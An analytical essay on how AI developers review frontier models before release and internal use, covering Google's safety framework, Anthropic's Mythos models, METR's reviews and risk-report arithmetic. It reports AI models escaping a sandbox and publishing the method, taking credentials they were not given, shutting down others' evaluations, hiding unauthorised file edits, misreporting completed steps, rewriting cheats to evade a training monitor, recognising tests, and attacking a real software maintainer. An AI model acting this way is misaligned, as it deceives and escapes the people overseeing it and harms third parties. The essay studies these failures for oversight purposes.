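Other labels can have a similar effect. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. It had published one for GPT-4o, even though it promoted GPT-4.1 as the more capable model. Google said in April 2025 that it would publish its fuller reports once per model family. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who worried that this would leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, for example.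 Such versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

### Many small updates

A company that calls each change a minor update can also end up with a much more capable model that it has never fully reviewed. Suppose the hacking test has a critical level of 70 and an alert threshold of 60, and the company requires a full review for any gain of 10 points or more. It starts with a fully reviewed model that scores 40 and releases five updates, each of which adds 6 points. The model now scores 70, the critical level, but no single update was large enough to require a full review.

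| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 2 | 52 | 6 | 12 (full review) |
| Update 3 | 58 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 4 | 64 | 6 | 12 (full review) |
| Update 5 | 70 | 6 | 6 |

If the company compares each update with the one before, it never carries out a review, even though the fifth update reaches the critical level. If it compares each update with the last version it fully reviewed, it carries out two reviews. The second gives a score of 64, above the alert threshold, so the company can prepare stronger safeguards before the next update. The fifth update still doesn't trigger a review, so the company needs the alert threshold as well as the comparison with the last fully reviewed version.

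Version 3.1 of Google's framework uses the second kind of comparison but does not specify how large a "material" increase is. Small gains are also hard to measure. On Google's benchmark of hacking skills, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of 48 challenges and the May version solved 22. Each challenge is worth about two percentage points, so a gain of a few points could easily be due to chance.

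The quicker check can also miss a change that general benchmarks don't measure. An update might make a model better at virology without raising its scores in mathematics or coding. Google may run some of the early-warning tests on such an update, but the framework doesn't require it to. And because Google usually does the check after post-training, it could overlook an improvement from another source, such as a new tool that lets the model operate laboratory software.

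### The Gemini 4 releases of late 2026

Google has published more since the dispute. In November 2025, it issued a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). On 30 September 2026, it gave only a limited group access to Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

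Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, at more than 90 pages. It assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels, and covers independent testing, resistance to jailbreaks and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. It also examines whether the model recognised tests of its weapons knowledge and deliberately did badly on them. Google found that people were automating some parts of AI research with its models, but that this had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven pages and no results on any of these dangers. But the Argon report came out after limited access began, so some outsiders probably had the model before they could read Google's full case for it.

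Google announced Carbon four weeks after Argon's limited release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest model yet, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. If Carbon comes from the same foundational training run as Argon, Google's framework treats it as a version of the same model, and Google decides whether enough has changed to require a new full assessment. Better hacking ability would be a strong reason to carry one out.

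Limited access like Argon's greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse a model and gives Google time to test further. It also makes the exemption for trusted testers more important. The framework does not specify how many people a company can admit before a small, low-risk deployment becomes a release that needs the full assessment.

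## Claude Mythos Preview and review before internal use

Google's fullest assessment comes before a model's first deployment outside the company, and by then employees may have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, on 24 February 2026. The company published the model's system card six weeks later, on 7 April. It had also held a separate 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely, its first review of this kind.

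### How a model can do harm before release

An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a released one in some respects, because its developer gives it access that no customer has. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally to write code, generate data and help train other models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) identifies six ways such a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. It could do deliberately poor work across safety research, or undermine particular projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. It could also copy itself out of the company, or keep unauthorised copies running inside it. Mythos Preview had so much access that Anthropic could not rule out any of the six for lack of opportunity.

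Outsiders could also steal a model's weights and run it without the developer's filters. The weights are worth stealing whether or not the company has released the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April that Mythos was a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It put security ahead of other work and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By then, staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than a month.

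Effects on later models may be the hardest to undo. If a flawed model helps to build its successor, reviewers who examine the successor just before release may find the problem only after months of work, or miss it. In April, Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for automated research, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. By November, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

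### The 24-hour review

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a further step, according to the model's system card. A small group had 24 hours to test the first usable version before other staff could use it in tools such as Claude Code, where a model can run commands and change files by itself.

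Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. In an automated audit, another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team also audited a variant of the model after suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test. They checked whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

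The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own. It refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead.

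### What emerged in internal use

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review. In one later test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Other early versions searched computer memory for passwords and keys that staff had chosen not to give them. When asked to stop a single evaluation, one version also shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a few cases, the model hid what it had done. For example, after finding a way to edit files without permission, it made sure the edits would not appear in the record of changes.

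Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Anthropic believes the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. It also acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them.

A one-day review was likely to miss behaviour this rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Suppose reviewers run 1,000 copies of a model on tasks that each take eight hours. They can finish 3,000 sessions in a day, which gives them about a 0.3% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million sessions. If they see no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A company whose agents complete a million sessions a month should expect the behaviour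 about once a month.

Extra days would have helped only partly. Anthropic's automated auditor can't easily imitate very long working sessions, which is where the worst incidents happened. A small group of testers also can't reproduce the variety of work across a whole company, but adding testers defeats the purpose of holding the model back. Widening access in stages, starting with staff whose work gives the model little opportunity to cause damage, could ease this conflict.

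Anthropic had some warning from training. During much of training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 1 in 2,000 episodes and succeeded in about 1 in 10,000, often enough to show up in a modest sample. Before deployment, Anthropic had also noticed cheating that loosely resembled the later incidents, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because misbehaviour was common in tests, whereas Anthropic had weaker evidence of this kind and went ahead with deployment.

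Internal use also served as a test of the model. Anthropic added training exercises that penalised destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra access, and it saw no clear cover-ups in the final version. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on an earlier version and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

### A better-behaved model that carried more risk

In the risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers harm from the model's own actions and excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Anthropic separately considered how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security.

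Anthropic also described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The system card compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it ten times as many unsupervised tasks, there will be five times as many incidents. Each incident could also do more damage because the new model is more capable.

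Several of the usual reasons for confidence were weaker than before. Earlier models had shown no sign of coherent harmful goals in wide use, but Anthropic gave that record less weight because Mythos Preview differed more from its predecessor than earlier models had from theirs. A technical error had also exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that scored its answers in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Scoring a model's reasoning can teach it to hide incriminating thoughts, and Anthropic was unsure whether this had happened. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested.

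Anthropic also tested the monitoring it uses during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic cheats. Staff then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheats the monitor had caught, for up to ten rounds, and showed it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of these cheats fell below the monitor's threshold for treating them as severe. In a revision three days later, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this exercise covered only one key component of the monitoring.

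Anthropic did not think these errors were dangerous at the model's current level of ability, but it wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It judged the risk "very low" based on many imperfect pieces of evidence. No test could have measured the risk directly, because the harm is an increase in the probability of some later disaster. Anthropic's example of a large increase is a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 1 in 1,000, a model could raise it to 1.5 in 1,000 without anyone noticing.

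### METR's study of agents at four companies

METR, an outside evaluation group, examined a similar danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, a period that includes the first three weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. METR also received confidential information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how the companies used and monitored them.

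METR assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

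This is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating. A few unauthorised agents that staff could find and stop would be a serious security failure but would probably not make a global catastrophe much more likely. The two assessments have different implications for when to review models. METR designed its exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything, so it can cover models that never reach the public.

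The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but they could decide which of their confidential information appeared in it. METR acknowledges that a company expecting an unflattering result could also have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, without the public knowing. METR says it sometimes left out critical remarks that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also depends on good relations with the companies, and says that this affected its choices. Its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more persuasive because most of the pressure was towards a milder report.

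### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because of its hacking ability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, the simulated corporate networks had no active defenders, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment.

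Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. The programme was meant to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic urged the partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

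Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. Under the policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it judged the risk from new kinds of biological weapon to be low even if it released the model generally. It decided to restrict access based on what the model could do. That worked in this case, but a company under more commercial pressure could have followed the same policy and released the model.

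Access restrictions can also fail. The flaw that gave a few contractors direct access to Anthropic's models exposed Mythos Preview too.

### Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test

Anthropic later released a more advanced model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against malicious hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 runs without them for selected partners. In the system card for the pair, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk "very low". Anthropic originally wrote "low" in the summary, then corrected it on 25 June to match the rest of the document.

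The following month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. During the exercise, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and said no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario with changes. In one variation, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often. But when the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to predict what it will do in the middle of a task.

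In August, Anthropic gave a preliminary explanation of this incident and three others in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests. Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning", in which a model that has been told its surroundings are simulated explains away signs that they are real. It also blamed recklessness, since the models were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, and it thought the design of the tests had contributed. In October, the company called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

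The replays are evidence against the more forgiving explanation. If the model attacked mainly because it thought no real people were involved, telling it otherwise should have reduced the attacks. The model may not have believed the statement, since models encounter many artificial scenarios in training. But it could then also doubt a true statement of this kind in ordinary use.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an old and a new model both attack in 20% of runs where they don't mention a test and 2% of runs where they do. If the old model mentions a test in 10% of runs and the new one in 80%, the overall attack rate falls from about 18% to 6%. A reviewer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the new model is much safer, even though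 it attacks just as often as the old one when it doesn't mention a test.

The incident shows that readers could learn little from the "very low" rating about what the model might do. It does not prove the rating wrong, because an attack on one software project is far from a global catastrophe, and the institute had run the model without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic had described motivated reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, so its reviewers knew about these tendencies but not how far they could go. The company had also concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of the models. It later acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside parties, where testers often switch safeguards off.

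Anthropic also looked for causes in training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations. Anthropic concluded that cheating during training can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions, though it did not think this was the only cause. The result suggests that reviews before internal use should examine the training exercises as well as the finished model.

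### The November 2026 pause and the case for withholding

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, along with two measures that affect earlier stages of development. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. No incident prompted the delay in training.

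| Measure | What it delays | Length | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | Public access to new frontier models | Until filters against misuse improve | Misuse by outsiders |
| Delay in pretraining | Training of the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Theft or misalignment of those models |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Effects on successors |

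Delaying pretraining and pausing releases are easy to confuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the delay in pretraining as a pause in the next model's release. A company can pause releases and continue training, or delay one training run and still release models it has already finished.

Withholding a model is a strong protection against misuse. If 1 in 10 million people would use a model for a serious attack, a release to 100 million people would reach about ten of them, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of employing at least one. Withholding also gives the company time to improve its filters, and it can still release the model later.

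But withholding a model does much less to reduce the risk from the model's own actions. Suppose the model tries to tamper with its successor in 1 of every 10 million tasks involving training code, and the company runs a million such tasks a month. The company should expect an attempt about every ten months, whether or not the public can use the model. The risk could even rise if the company uses the computing power it saves by not releasing the model to run more agents internally. The company would also lose some of the evidence that outside users and researchers provide.

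An internal model can also affect people outside the company. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found them. The results did not break the main US standards. If they had, Anthropic would have had a way to attack other people's systems, found by a model it had not released.

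The 14-day waiting period addresses internal use more directly, because it gives staff time to examine a model before it helps build another. It is 14 times as long as the review of Mythos Preview, but it restricts only one kind of use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that applying it to every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Both estimates are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

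In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the law should go further. The first of five proposed principles for legislation would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began to train it or deploy it internally. Governments could block internal use as well as public release if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

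Lifland supports the assessments and the power to block, but would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland also doubts that a well-defined procedure could keep contested judgments out of decisions to block a model, as Amodei hopes, because the science of assessing these risks is not good enough. The review of Mythos Preview illustrates the problem, since an official who read its findings on the first day would have read that the model refused to steal its own weights and that the team recommended going ahead.

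## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

The "very low" ratings for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 came from a system that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. Until then, the company had made its main argument about catastrophic risk separately for each model, as it did for Claude Opus 4. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes that argument in a risk report, which it publishes every few months and which covers its important models together. METR has reviewed parts of several of these reports and has mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but it has disputed some of the reasons for them.

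### What version 3.4 requires

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It calls for a risk report every three to six months, describing the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, and the period it covered ended on 15 July, the full 30 days earlier.

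Anthropic's risk reports cover every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. They automatically cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

On this timetable, the information in the latest report could be seven months old by the time the next one appears. The policy therefore has two triggers for extra analysis.

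| Event | What Anthropic publishes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months pass | A full risk report | End of that period |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | On release |
| It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | Within 30 days |

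Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and the 30 days start when it makes the determination, not when staff begin using the model.

Anthropic's own experts draft each report, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as under version 2.2. The board and the trust must now explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk added relative to other developers' models.

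The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version of the report omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. According to thezvi, the Trust did not request one for the August report, although METR reviewed two sections anyway.

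When a review is required, outside reviewers get a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. But the chief executive does not have to wait for their comments before acting. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

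### The promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

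Anthropic argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

This argument depends on how much more reckless rivals would become if one developer paused. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and the other two, without its example, rise to 2% each, the total rises to about 4%. If they rise only to 1.2% each, the total falls to about 2.4% and the pause was worthwhile. The break-even point is 1.5% each. Nobody has measured how rivals would react, and the company making the estimate would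 lose money by pausing.

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two circumstances. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

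The current commitment does not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to. Its pause in general releases in November 2026 was a voluntary step of this kind. The change is a real loss for anyone who valued the old commitment because it would hold under competitive pressure, which is greatest in a close race. The old promise may have been less firm than it sounded, though. Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, and it had narrowed the security standard eight days before Opus 4 became the first model to need it.

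In return, readers get more information. Anthropic must state the absolute level of risk from its models, even when it believes its share of the industry's total is small, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

### How the August report reasons about misalignment

The misalignment part of the August report works as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants. The method breaks a broad conclusion into smaller claims, so a critic can see how the claims support each other and attack the weakest.

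Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model. As in the Mythos Preview risk update, the danger is a model that uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. Misalignment that arises naturally in training can take three forms:

- Known misalignment is behaviour that staff have already observed, such as reckless shortcuts to finish a task.
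- Unknown pervasive misalignment is a severe flaw that nobody has found and that affects the model across a wide range of situations.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment is a severe, undiscovered flaw that appears only in particular situations.

The risk from each is a product of three numbers, and the total is their sum:

risk = probability × harm × share not prevented

Anthropic states its estimates in words. Known misalignment has certainly occurred, but Anthropic judges its expected harm to be low. It calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but says only that monitoring and other measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. For context-dependent misalignment, it judges the expected harm to be low and prevention likely. The numbers below are invented to match these descriptions, and harm is in arbitrary units.

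| Form of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Unknown pervasive | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 40% | 2 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 1 in 50 | 500 | 10% | 1 |

The total is 5. Multiplying any one estimate by ten multiplies its whole term by ten, and that term then dominates.

| Error in the estimates | Known | Pervasive | Context-dependent | Total |
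|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Known misalignment does ten times the harm | 20 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Pervasive misalignment is ten times as likely | 2 | 20 | 1 | 23 |
| Context-dependent misalignment is ten times as likely | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Both unknown forms are ten times as likely, and nothing is prevented | 20 | 50 | 100 | 170 |

The most important errors are those that could go unnoticed. Staff can study cases of known misalignment, so they would probably notice if these did ten times the expected harm. The estimate that 40% of pervasive harm would not be prevented can be too low by a factor of 2.5 at most. But staff would struggle to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of pervasive misalignment from a 1 in 100 chance. If Anthropic had trained ten comparable models and none were pervasively misaligned, the exact version of the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about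 26% on that chance. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as its alignment tests. It also cites experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models and found the bad behaviour easy to see.

The last row of the table describes what could happen if the report's first claim were false. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight staff use to evaluate and control them. Much of the report's later argument depends on inferring that a flaw is unlikely because nobody has seen it. If a model could hide its behaviour well, both that inference and the monitoring would fail, and the total would be 34 times as high.

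A similar dependence affects the argument about prevention. Anthropic expects a misaligned model to try something harmful repeatedly, so that monitors catch at least one attempt and staff can respond. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. That chance drops to 20% if the model tries only once, and to zero if all ten attempts use the same unmonitored route. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately, because a single successful attempt could cause them.

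### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In some of these incidents, Claude had broken into real systems during outside tests. None of these cases came close to a global catastrophe, but they weakened part of the evidence Anthropic had relied on, which was that it had never seen its models do serious harm on their own. The August rating did not fully account for Mythos 5's attack on a software project during the UK institute's exercise, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

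The search for these incidents also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as bad.

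When Anthropic published its February report, which covered Opus 4.6, an early version of that model had already gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, but the company did not learn of it for months. Anthropic also disclosed in August that contractor traffic had gone eleven months without biological weapons filters. The two problems had a similar cause, in that staff had checks that could have caught them but did not apply those checks everywhere. In the arithmetic above, the share not prevented therefore depends on how complete the list of monitored places is as well as how good the monitors are.

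Periodic reports prompt more scrutiny of older models' safeguards than reviews of new models do, because version 3.4 requires each report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. Thezvi called some of the August disclosures alarming, but had expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that Anthropic revealed them all.

### Missing threats and recognisable tests

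The sum counts only the harms that Anthropic has thought of. The August report lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe: the six in the Mythos Preview risk update, plus interference with research at other AI developers and with decisions in major governments. One of the eight claims is that this list of pathways is sufficient. Anthropic can support that claim by describing how carefully it searched for threats, but such a description can't show how many it missed. The summer's incidents don't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways, because the models attacked unrelated organisations to complete an assigned task. Anthropic can answer that those attacks were not catastrophic, and that a longer list would make the analysis harder without necessarily making it better.

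A more obvious omission from the wider policy is a threshold for people who use a model to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google both have one, and hacking ability was the main reason that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic's thresholds cover only known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, and automated research, so a reader of the risk report could see "low" ratings throughout and learn little about the danger that had most influenced Anthropic's release decisions.

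Test awareness affects the term that is already hardest to check. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a severe pervasive flaw, and that the tests would catch nine in ten flawed models and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000, the figure in the example. If flawed models usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only one in ten, the same result lowers the chance only to about 1 in 110. Reviewers could not tell from the result which catch rate is right, and the difference between the two chances is close to the factor of ten that more than quadrupled the total.

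Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations. It writes that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert capabilities, that relevant abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that context-dependent flaws may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes a review by Claude, which could help find errors but adds little independent evidence about whether Claude conceals flaws. Under the policy, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, reviewers should consider whether models have manipulated the evidence.

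### METR's reviews

METR first reviewed a trial report, in which Anthropic argued in October 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall rating.

METR was much more critical of the February 2026 report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a survey of 16 of its staff, that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted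 one missing answer as a negative one.

The missing answer makes little difference. Sixteen independent negative answers would be compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view, and fifteen with up to 18%. Even a perfect survey would measure what staff believe about the model, not what it can do, and colleagues who work on the same systems may overlook the same things.

METR also objected that the report overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and indicators that would give earlier warning. METR agreed with the rating because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic proposed changes, but METR's updated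 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

For the August report, METR reviewed misalignment and automated research separately and under different terms. The misalignment review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's argument can test its logic, but they can't discover an incident that the company has left out or not yet found.

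METR had far better access for the research section. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October, using internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

### Disagreement over a factor of two

Under the policy, AI crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold each year, doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of doubling the pace, since researchers also depend on computing power.

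In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold progress a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that no one could measure reliably. Rud.is adds that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to distinguish between its newest models.

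In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. AP (2026) reported that a separate METR assessment, published the same day, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the models had already crossed the threshold.

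The threshold is difficult to assess partly because it keeps changing. On 8 July, a week before the report's coverage date, Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and left the overall rate of progress steady. This definition is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway progress, but Anthropic adopted it by rewriting a rule that was hard to apply and that the company was close to triggering.

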